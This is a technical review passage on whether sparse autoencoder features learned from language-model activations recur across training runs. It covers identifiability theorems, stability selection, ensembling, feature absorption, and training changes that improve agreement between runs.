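The amount of data that the theorem asks for is far out of reach. For a dictionary of $m$ features, a sufficient number of data vectors is

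$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m.$$

With 16,384 features and 64 of them active, this is more than $10^{186}$. Much less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show it.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when the learned dictionary is too large. Suppose there are 1,000 true features, and each occurs in eight of the combinations the theorem uses. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 1,010 features contains at least 930 of the true ones, but it guarantees nothing for a dictionary of 1,143 or more. SAE researchers choose the width without knowing how many true features there are.

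Tang and colleagues analyse an approximate loss for very sparse data, in which usually only one true feature is active at a time. They show that, even when the activations are sums of true directions, an SAE with more units than there are true features can reduce this loss to zero without any unit matching a true feature. This is consistent with Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, which limits the size of the dictionary and requires varied combinations of features.

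Training can also stop before it reaches the best solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an SAE with two units has to learn two perpendicular features that never occur together. One unit fires for both features and always produces the point halfway between them, while the other unit never fires. The total squared error is 1, and a small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce it, even though a correct dictionary would have no error.

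The working unit can also point anywhere between the two true features, provided the encoder is adjusted to match, because any improvement on one feature makes the other worse by the same amount. Two runs that stop here would therefore usually learn different directions. The auxiliary loss for inactive features could move such a run out of this state, so the example does not show how often real SAEs stop this way.

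These two cases violate the last two conditions of Ghosh and colleagues' theorem that SAEs trained on different fractions of the data should agree in the limit. The plane violates identifiability, and the stuck run violates the requirement that training approach the best possible loss.

### Stable directions, unstable codes

A researcher who freezes the dictionary still has to recover the codes by regression, with the dictionary as the design matrix. With 64 active features, the randomised lasso's sparse-eigenvalue condition would have to hold for sets of up to about 332,000 columns, but the dictionary has only 16,384 columns, in 768 dimensions.

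The restricted isometry property (RIP) used for the bagged lasso also fails. It would have to hold with a constant below 0.414 for every set of 128 columns, but the constant is about 0.98 even for a typical set of 128 random directions in 768 dimensions.

Even a perfectly stable dictionary can have unstable codes. The proof by Nelson and colleagues uses a dictionary in which two pairs of directions span the same plane, so an encoder can use either pair and produce the same reconstruction.

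Their construction may need negative strengths, which ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs do not allow, but the compass gives an example without them. If a frozen dictionary of eight directions consists of one compass and a copy rotated by 45°, almost every activation can be coded exactly with two features from the first compass or with two from the second. The TopK objective with $k = 2$ does not distinguish between these codes. A lasso penalty would favour the two directions nearest to the activation, since they need the smallest total strength.

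The problem also appears in practice. When Nelson and colleagues retrained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But for the same input, only 40% of the features that either SAE activated were active in both.

They then prove a positive result that relaxes the RIP. Their approximate version must hold only for combinations that occur in the data. For any two inputs, the features active on either one must together satisfy the RIP with a constant $\delta < 1$. The theorem also needs the following conditions:

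- **Varied supports.** For every feature, two inputs must exist whose active features have only that one in common.
- **Varied strengths.** For each set of $k$ features that are active together, the strengths must fill a region of positive volume in $k$ dimensions.
- **Low error.** Both SAEs must reconstruct every activation with an error of at most $\epsilon$, which has to be small enough.

Under these conditions, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. If $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are matched directions with their signs aligned, then

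$$\|d_i - d'_i\|_2 \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how varied the strengths are. The difference shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error.

The idea of the proof is geometric. Each set of active features spans a subspace. If both SAEs accurately reconstruct many varied activations from that subspace, their corresponding subspaces must nearly coincide. Two subspaces that share exactly one feature intersect in a line along that feature's direction, and the other SAE's corresponding subspaces must intersect in nearly the same line.

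The compass does not meet these conditions. An activation between north and east and another between south and west together use all four directions, which are linearly dependent in a plane, so the approximate RIP fails. If strengths could be negative, two perpendicular directions would be enough and the RIP would hold exactly, but nearly every activation would use both directions, so the supports would not vary enough to separate them.

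Nelson and colleagues later checked the main argument in the proof language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak. Inputs that activate the same set of features in one SAE might activate several different sets in the other, but the proof requires a varied group of inputs that all activate one set in the first SAE and one set in the second. The condition on volume repairs the proof by guaranteeing that such a group exists.

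Real SAEs have far more error than the theorem allows. With 40 active features, activations of length one and a perfect RIP constant of zero, the error can be at most about 0.7% of an activation's length. The TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of about 41%. Their dictionary directions also overlapped more than random ones. On Nelson and colleagues' measure, which is zero for perpendicular directions, sets of about 80 dictionary directions scored 0.18, compared with about 0.10 for random directions.

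An SAE that fails these conditions may still be stable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what might improve agreement than as a guarantee for current SAEs.

### The guarantee that survives

Shah and Samworth's bound treats each fit as a black box, so an SAE run can replace the lasso. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run on a fresh half-sample contains a match for feature $i$ of a reference list chosen in advance. As in regression, the feature then passes a threshold $\pi$ above one half with probability at most $p_i^2/(2\pi - 1)$.

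The proof assumes that the two runs in each complementary pair are independent, so they need separate seeds as well as separate texts. Suppose a feature appears with 60% of seeds, regardless of the data. With separate seeds, both runs contain it 36% of the time. If both runs use the same randomly drawn seed, this rises to 60%, and the bound no longer holds.

The guarantee is useful for features that rarely reappear. About 1,600 of the 16,384 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting had an estimated reappearance probability of at most 5%. If the same were true of SAEs trained on half-samples, each of these features would have at most a 0.3% chance of passing a threshold of 0.9, so on average no more than about five of the 1,600 would pass.

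The bound is much less informative for features that recur fairly often. The table compares it with the exact probability that a feature passes when each of 20 runs uses new text and a new seed, and passing requires a match in at least 18 runs.

| Chance of a match in one run | Half-samples: limit on the chance of passing | 20 independent runs: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | practically zero |
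| 25% | 8% | practically zero |
| 50% | 31% | 0.02% |
| 75% | 70% | 9% |
| 90% | no limit | 68% |

In both columns, passing is evidence only that the training procedure would probably find the feature again. In the plane example, every direction has a match probability of 1 at a similarity threshold of 0.7, so none of them counts as an error under the bound.

### Errors that every run repeats

A stricter similarity threshold reveals arbitrary angles, but a stronger bias in training can make a wrong feature recur almost exactly. Feature absorption is the clearest known example.

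Suppose a language model has one direction for fruit and a perpendicular one for apples, and every apple activates both. A faithful SAE would use two features for an apple, each with strength 1. But the SAE can instead learn an apple feature that includes the fruit direction and a fruit feature that fires on every fruit except apples, so the apple feature absorbs part of the fruit concept.

*A is for Absorption*, the study that analysed this problem, includes a proof that absorption leaves reconstruction perfect and lowers the sparsity penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In the fruit example, the apple feature can point along the apple direction plus $\delta$ times the fruit direction. With directions of length one, the total strength needed for an apple is

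$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The ordinary single-pass encoder can produce these strengths exactly. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, full absorption has a similar benefit because it frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

This incentive is present in every run, whatever the seed or half-sample. If training follows it fully, the apple feature points in the same direction each time and has a selection frequency of 100%, but its similarity to the true apple direction is only 0.71. The fruit feature also recurs in every run, with the correct decoder direction, but it never fires on apples, so a fruit detector based on it would miss them.

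Tang and colleagues also prove that hierarchical concepts can produce absorption patterns in which training can settle. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reviews related studies using small artificial data sets and reports that they generally find ordinary SAEs learn the true features in favourable settings but fail in specific ways, including absorption, when concepts are hierarchical.

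Hierarchies can also lead an SAE to merge several specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays off under a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. Suppose that $k$ related concepts are active together, such as several kinds of fruit. Coding them separately costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. Coding them with one shared direction costs only $\lambda$, but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each concept, where $\alpha$ measures how far the concepts differ from the shared direction. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

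$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the switch from separate features to a shared one occurred within 15% of this value.

If the penalty is well above this value, merging the concepts lowers the loss in every run, so checking whether runs agree will not reveal the problem. Training at several penalties might reveal it, because the separate features should return once the penalty is low enough. This test would be less useful for absorption in the fruit example, because absorption there lowers the loss at any positive penalty.

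## Does keeping the features that recur give a better dictionary?

In the closest published test, a dictionary built from recurring features was more reproducible than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. It was not clearly better in other ways. On average, recurring features carry more of the information that GPT-2's predictions depend on, but keeping only those features would also discard rare ones that are probably real.

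### Building one dictionary from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built their pool of features from up to 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They then started each new SAE, of the original size, from either the pool's most reproducible features, its least reproducible features or a random sample. They trained each new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The SAE built from the most reproducible features explained nearly the same share of variance as an ordinary SAE. The one built from a random sample of features did equally well or slightly worse; the paper describes it both ways. The one built from the least reproducible features did much worse, and was worse even than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. Unstable features fill fewer dimensions than stable ones, so a dictionary made only of unstable features probably covers the rest of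 activation space badly.

The random sample performed well, which suggests that recurrence matters less for reconstruction than it first appears. A stable feature enters the pool only once, because later copies count as duplicates, while every run adds new unstable features. A random sample from a large pool therefore contains many features that rarely recur, but brief tuning made up most or all of the difference.

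Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the most reproducible selection with an ordinary SAE on four standard tests. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Test | What it measures | Ordinary SAE | Most reproducible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy in detecting a concept from the single best feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | How well a written description predicts when a feature fires | 0.818 | 0.850 |
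| Spurious correlation removal | How well deleting 20 features rids a classifier of a misleading cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting 20 features for one class affects only that class | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The differences are small and reported without error bars. These tests are also a poor guide to which features a dictionary contains. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens sometimes beat those trained on 500 million on sparse probing and automatic interpretation, even though in some settings only 1% or 2% of their features matched.

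The pooled SAE also used far more compute. Ten source runs use 10 billion tokens in total, and training a single SAE on 10 billion tokens also makes it more stable. A comparison at equal compute would show which approach uses the tokens better. Large pools may not be necessary, though, since most of the selected features already had high reappearance probabilities with four source runs.

In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show, tuning partly undid the selection. Every selected feature began with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but some had fallen below that by the end. The researchers conclude that less reproducible directions can be useful for reconstruction.

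### Where the experiment departs from stability selection

All 96 runs used the same data, so a feature that comes from a quirk of the text sample could recur in every run and rank near the top. Training the runs on half-samples of the data would expose at least some of these features.

The experiment also ranks features instead of setting a threshold, and it keeps features that reappear in as few as 30% of runs. Stability selection's error bound applies only to thresholds above 50%, so it does not limit how many unreliable features entered this dictionary.

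Another difference is that the candidate features, their frequencies and the evidence that the finished dictionary is stable all came from the same runs. An independent test would be to build a second dictionary from 96 new runs and measure how well the two agree.

Finally, the frequencies describe the features before tuning. Saveliev and colleagues, working on DNA sequences, avoid this problem by repeating the whole selection procedure on every half-sample, including the last step that cuts the list to its final length. Doing the same for a pooled SAE would mean repeating the source runs, the pooling and the tuning on each half-sample. With ten source runs and 100 half-samples, that requires training 1,000 SAEs before any tuning, which is feasible only for small models.

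### Joining dictionaries without selecting

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined SAEs without discarding any features. Their first method, naive bagging, trains $J$ SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. They call it naive because, unlike ordinary bagging, it does not resample the data. They avoided resampling to isolate the effect of the starting weights, and because they considered it impractical for such large data sets.

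Averaging the reconstructions amounts to placing the dictionaries side by side and dividing every strength by $J$:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{x}^{(j)} = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_i \frac{z_i^{(j)}}{J}\,d_i^{(j)} + \bar{b},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset. Eight SAEs therefore make a dictionary eight times as wide, with about eight times as many features active on each token. This avoids the problem of averaging unmatched columns, but it leaves up to eight near-copies of every stable feature.

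Their second method, boosting, trains the SAEs one after another. Each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the final reconstruction is the sum of all the SAEs' outputs.

The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE and with an expanded SAE, which has as many features as the whole ensemble. The stability score is the average similarity between each feature and its best match anywhere in four repetitions of the same procedure.

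| Model | Measure | Single SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting | Expanded SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance explained | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| Pythia-160M | Variance explained | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Variance explained | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.948 |
| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
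| Gemma 2-2B | Stability | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.268 |

The reconstruction results show how much of an SAE's error depends on its seed. With the data fixed, the expected squared error of $J$ averaged SAEs is $B + V/J$, where $B$ is the error that averaging cannot remove and $V$ is the part that varies between seeds. On Pythia-160M the error was 33.0 for one SAE and 24.7 for eight, which gives $V \approx 9.4$ and $B \approx 23.5$. Averaging could therefore remove at most 29% of a single SAE's error. The same calculation gives 18% for GELU-1L and 77% for Gemma 2-2B.

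Gadgil and colleagues report that ensembles are more stable, but for naive bagging the gain comes from how they measure stability. Each feature in the ensemble comes from an ordinary SAE, so bagging doesn't make it more likely to reappear. The score rises because the measure compares each ensemble feature with the features of 32 other SAEs, but compares each feature of a single SAE with those of only four. Boosting has the same advantage and still scores about the same as a single SAE, so its individual features are probably less reproducible.

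The comparison with the expanded SAE is fairer because both sides have the same number of candidates, and boosting scores much higher. However, the expanded SAE had to match the boosted ensemble's total number of active features. Wide dictionaries with many active features often agree poorly between seeds, so the expanded SAE's low score may be weak evidence for boosting.

The duplicates in naive bagging help with some tasks and badly hurt others. On Pythia-160M, the accuracy of the best single feature in detecting the sentiment of product reviews rose from 66% to 70%, but the score for targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.264 to 0.016. If every concept has eight copies, deleting 20 features removes only two or three concepts. The boosted ensemble, which has fewer duplicates, scored 0.270. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their pool and lost much less on this test,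 so removing them is probably worthwhile when combining SAEs for interventions.

### What recurrence indicates

To test whether recurring features matter more, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features from the code. They compared deleting $N$ stable features with deleting $4N$ unstable ones, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable features). The unstable sets were active about 1.6 times as often in total, but deleting them barely reduced the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Deleting the stable features worsened both measures much more.

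Stable features are also easier to describe. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which passages would activate the feature. Perfect predictions were about 4.5 times as common for stable features as for unstable ones.

The descriptions also differed in content. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable features and 32% of those for stable features. For example, one unstable feature fired on words beginning with "wr", and one stable feature fired on "no longer" and similar negations. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new ones into the two groups without knowing what the labels meant.

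Some of the unstable features look like arbitrary groupings. One responds to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", which have nothing obvious in common. An SAE with too few features to represent every English word fragment separately might well combine real fragments into different, arbitrary groups in each run.

Lim and colleagues add evidence that recurring features are similar in when they fire, as well as in direction. In their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a stable feature and its match in another run fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the second-best match was almost zero. They also found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary recur more often than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because there seem to be more ways to divide up a crowded region. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts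 that every run has to represent, but they did not test what the features do in the model.

A good description alone is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on automatic interpretation and reconstruction as SAEs for the trained models. A random network's activations still reflect which words are in the input text, and that may be enough for a plausible description.

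Recurrence does separate the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, while many descriptions still scored well. This is the best argument for checking recurrence, because it detects a failure that the usual scores don't. However, the result is evidence about a dictionary as a whole, and an individual feature may fail to recur for other reasons.

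### Important features that do not recur

The masking test used random draws, which can hide a small group of unusual features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) instead removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. A random 50 would have included about 27 without a match. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in several Pythia models and in Qwen-2.5-7B.

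This happens because these models produce massive activations, extremely large values concentrated in a few dimensions and token positions. A single direction then accounts for more than 90% of the variance. An SAE could represent that direction with one feature, but several features that each point partly along it work just as well if their other components cancel. The TopK loss does not penalise activation strength, so it does not favour the simpler solution, and each run learns a different set. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles and found 38 to 106 of them per model, about 1% of the features that fire.

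Removing one tile does a lot of damage because the others no longer cancel properly. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the main direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. The high ranking therefore reflects how the SAE happened to divide the direction, and does not mean the language model relies on a concept that other runs missed.

Filtering out features similar to the main direction solves most of the problem. When Delisle and Tan excluded every feature with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to that direction, 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining features recurred. In two Gemma models, where one direction is less dominant, the top features were highly reproducible without the filter. These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million different tokens, so the proportions may differ in larger ones.

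Tiles also complicate pooling. Selecting by recurrence would discard most of them, but the new SAE would still have to reconstruct the main direction, and tuning might create new tiles. This could partly explain why some selected features became less reproducible during tuning, though nobody appears to have checked.

### The loss of rare features

Features that rarely fire are the least likely to recur, but some of them have clear interpretations. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, features that appeared in only one of the nine runs had worse descriptions on average, but a significant fraction of them, including the feature for Supreme Court citations described earlier, had good ones.

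Given the results on random networks, a good description does not by itself show that such a feature is real. The zinc-binding features in the protein model also had poor matches, but they are stronger evidence because database annotations supported them. At least some features that fail a recurrence test therefore respond to something real.

The masking test averages the loss over all tokens, so it cannot show that losing these features is harmless. If a feature fires on one token in a million, removing it changes the average loss by roughly a millionth of its effect on that token. A feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour would look unimportant even if it strongly affected the model when it fired.

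Pooling many runs makes rare features easier to find, but keeping only the most frequent features then removes the rare ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 rare concepts and each training run has a 20% chance of finding each one. An ordinary SAE contains about 200 of them, and a pool of 96 runs contains practically all 1,000. But if the new dictionary keeps only features found in at least 30% of runs, it will contain almost none of these concepts, so it covers them worse than a single ordinary SAE does.

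Someone who wants a small set of features to reuse can reasonably accept that loss. For finding rare behaviour, it is better to keep the whole pool, record how often each feature recurs, and test the infrequent ones in other ways.

Some unstable features may also be worth keeping as a group. In regression, *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes a version of stability selection for subspaces. The method computes the projection onto the space spanned by the selected variables in each half-sample, then uses the average of these projections to judge whether a set of variables is stable. A similar method for SAEs could keep a plane that appears in every run, even if each run divides it into different features.

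## Can a single training run be made reproducible instead?

A single training run can be made only partly reproducible. Several changes to SAE training make runs agree more, and they need far less compute than an ensemble. On language models, though, none of them makes the whole dictionary reproducible, and the gains often come with worse reconstruction, denser codes or fewer working features. Another approach is to leave training unchanged and use one finished SAE to predict which features another run would find.

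### Choosing a different sparsifier

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and varied only the starting weights between runs of each type. One type, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets strengths below that threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Another, HierarchicalTopK, trains the same dictionary at several values of $k$ at once.

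| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
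| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With 62 active features, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK with 64. With 91 active features, ReLU explains about as much variance as TopK does with 32, and 76% of its features are stable, compared with 62% for TopK. A researcher can therefore gain stability by accepting denser codes instead of worse reconstruction. JumpReLU requires a smaller increase in density. With 93 active features, it explains as much variance as TopK does with 80 and has about a third as many unstable features.

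TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly identical results at 64 active features, so Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to the hard limit on how many features can be active. The penalty on activation strengths may also help ReLU SAEs by discouraging sets of features that cancel each other out, which Delisle and Tan found in TopK SAEs.

The ranking may not hold in every setting. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. *Ablating Archetypes* mentions different shares of dead features (features that never fire) as a possible reason.

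### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook add the squared weights of the SAE to its loss:

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_F^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_F^2\right).$$

The decoder directions have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty shrinks only the encoder weights. A feature loses these weights and stops working if it improves reconstruction too little to offset the penalty.

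They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds per setting. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, the penalty raised the share of live features common to the runs from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left about 90% of the dictionary dead. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 features stayed live, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in percentage.

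Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but they did not train one. Their baseline was also poor. Without the penalty, live features had an average similarity of at most 0.32 to their best match in another run. Lim and colleagues obtained 0.79 on the same layer from ordinary TopK SAEs with 8,192 features. The penalty raised the average to about 0.7, still below Lim and colleagues' figure, so it may do little for an SAE that has already converged.

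Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote text. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text moved toward the concept in the feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. These rates exclude features without a valid description, which were 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none of the 300 from the ordinary one. Counting them as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%.

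### Linking the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each feature's encoder weights $w_i$ by its decoder direction $d_i$. If an activation consists only of $d_i$ at some strength, the encoder reads that strength correctly, before adding its bias, exactly when $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. In ordinary SAEs this product tends to be near either 1 or 0, and features near 0 are less likely to turn up in another SAE. Aligned training makes it equal 1 for every feature by computing the encoder weights from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

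$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|_2^2}\, d_i.$$

The method adds no settings to tune. Brzozowski and Chung tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. At equal sparsity, the aligned SAEs generally reconstructed better than ordinary ones. The share of dead features in the smallest ReLU SAEs fell from about 20% to near zero. A stricter constraint that sets the encoder weights equal to the decoder direction also reduced dead features but worsened reconstruction.

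The evidence on stability is more limited. In Brzozowski and Chung's training curves for Gemma, aligned SAEs with different seeds stay closer together than ordinary ones. The curves average over all features, so part of the gap may come from removing dead ones. Suppose 80% of features have a similarity of 0.8 to their matches, and the other 20% are dead, stay near random directions and have a similarity of 0.1. The average is 0.66. Raising the dead features to 0.8 would bring the average to 0.80 without making any of the other features more reproducible.

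### Putting features in order

An ordinary SAE can list its features in any order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from the beginning of the list alone, for many different cut-off points $\ell$:

$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \,\Big\|x - \sum_{i\le \ell} z_i d_i\Big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the TopK code and $p_\ell$ is the weight on each cut-off. The feature at the top of the list contributes at every cut-off and the one at the bottom only when the list is complete, so training moves the most useful features to the top. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few cut-offs, which leaves the features between two cut-offs interchangeable.

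Wang and colleagues offer a proof that, under ideal conditions, the best solution is the true dictionary in order of frequency. This cannot hold in general when features occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features sometimes appear in the same activation. When only the top feature is used to reconstruct that activation, tilting it toward the other by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error at that cut-off in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The same tilt raises the error of the complete list only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so the best solution includes some tilt, and every run would share this bias.

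The method still did well in a simulation with 100 true features in 80 dimensions. Ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true directions and 0.66 to each other, compared with 0.48 and 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The ordinary runs resembled each other more than they resembled the true directions, so they probably shared some of their errors. Wang and colleagues aided training in this simulation by freezing features one at a time, which they did not do on language models. In another simulation, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives but had worse reconstruction.

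On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, the ordered SAEs' features near the top of the list were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the features further down and the dictionary as a whole were less stable. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAEs were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs with random cut-offs only for about the first 128 features, and they were less stable than Matryoshka SAEs with fixed cut-offs. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly worse on Gemma and took more compute to train.

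Features near the bottom of the list probably get too little training. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different text collections, and the dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the later features had barely moved from their shared starting point.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) instead divides the dictionary's features into groups, each with a target firing rate. Every 50 training steps, the method adjusts each feature's bias to bring its firing rate closer to the group's target. This reserves part of the dictionary for rare concepts, which often appear in one ordinary run but not another.

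### An SAE designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, one on top of another:

1. **Signed strengths.** The SAE keeps the $k$ strengths that are largest in absolute value, so a single direction can represent both a concept and its opposite.
2. **An overlap penalty.** The loss pushes apart the directions of features that are likely to be active together.
3. **A multistep encoder.** The encoder refines its code in five passes,

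$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(S z^{(t-1)} + W_{enc}(x-b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0,$$

where AbsTopK is the signed sparsifier and $S$ is a learned matrix. The opening pass is an ordinary encoder, and later passes can use the current code to correct for overlap between features.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and $k=40$ on synthetic data, Pythia-160M and DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In the table, "directions" is the average similarity between matched directions from different seeds. For a given input, "active" is the share of features active in either SAE that are active in both.

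| SAE, adding one change per row | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active | Pythia: error | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.166 | 0.84 | 52% |
| + signed strengths | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% | 0.177 | 0.86 | 52% |
| + overlap penalty | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% | 0.179 | 0.85 | 59% |
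| + multistep encoder | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% | 0.148 | 0.81 | 36% |

With all three changes, the SAE is almost perfectly reproducible on the synthetic data. But the baseline was at a disadvantage, because Nelson and colleagues generated the data with both positive and negative strengths. An ordinary TopK SAE would need two opposite directions for each of the 4,096 true features, and it had room for only half of those directions.

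On real activations, the multistep encoder reduced reconstruction error but made both directions and codes less reproducible than with the plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is probably optimisation, because the encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well. The result also shows that better reconstruction does not always improve agreement, even though their theorem guarantees agreement once the error is small enough.

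Signed strengths alone gave the best result on Pythia but increased error by about 7%. The overlap penalty, which was meant to stabilise the codes, did so only on DINOv2.

The multistep encoder increased training time on Pythia from about four hours to five. It could require a lot of compute and memory for wider dictionaries. If $S$ is a full matrix, it has 17 million entries for 4,096 features and 268 million for 16,384, ten times as many as the encoder and decoder combined.

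### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues kept ordinary TopK training and tried to predict which features would recur. They trained SAEs with three seeds at each of three values of $k$. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained a match and unstable if neither did, and they excluded features matched in only one.

After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. At $k=256$, the number of active features is half the dimension of the activation, so the code is hardly sparse. Dead features made up 69% of the dictionary at $k=256$, but they explain only part of the drop, because only about 16% of the live features were stable.

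Lim and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to six statistics of a single SAE. Five of them are a feature's firing frequency, its average strength when active, the length of its encoder weights, its encoder bias, and the increase in reconstruction error when it is removed. The remaining one is neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours $N_{10}(i)$ in the same dictionary:

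$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} d_i \cdot d_j.$$

At $k=64$, the six statistics together had an AUROC (the share of stable-unstable pairs ranked correctly) of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for crowding alone, 0.610 for firing frequency alone and 0.5 for guessing. Leaving out frequency made no difference. At $k=256$, the six together had an AUROC of only 0.708.

Crowding and stability both depend on cosine similarity, so the link between them could be an artefact of geometry. To check this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the original. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance.

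A predictor could save most of the compute an ensemble requires. Gerasimov and colleagues needed 96 runs to score the features of one dictionary, whereas computing the six statistics takes one run and about 1.3 million extra tokens. Fitting the predictor still requires training several SAEs, but these can be on a smaller model. The predictor from Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, almost as high as predictors fitted on those models.

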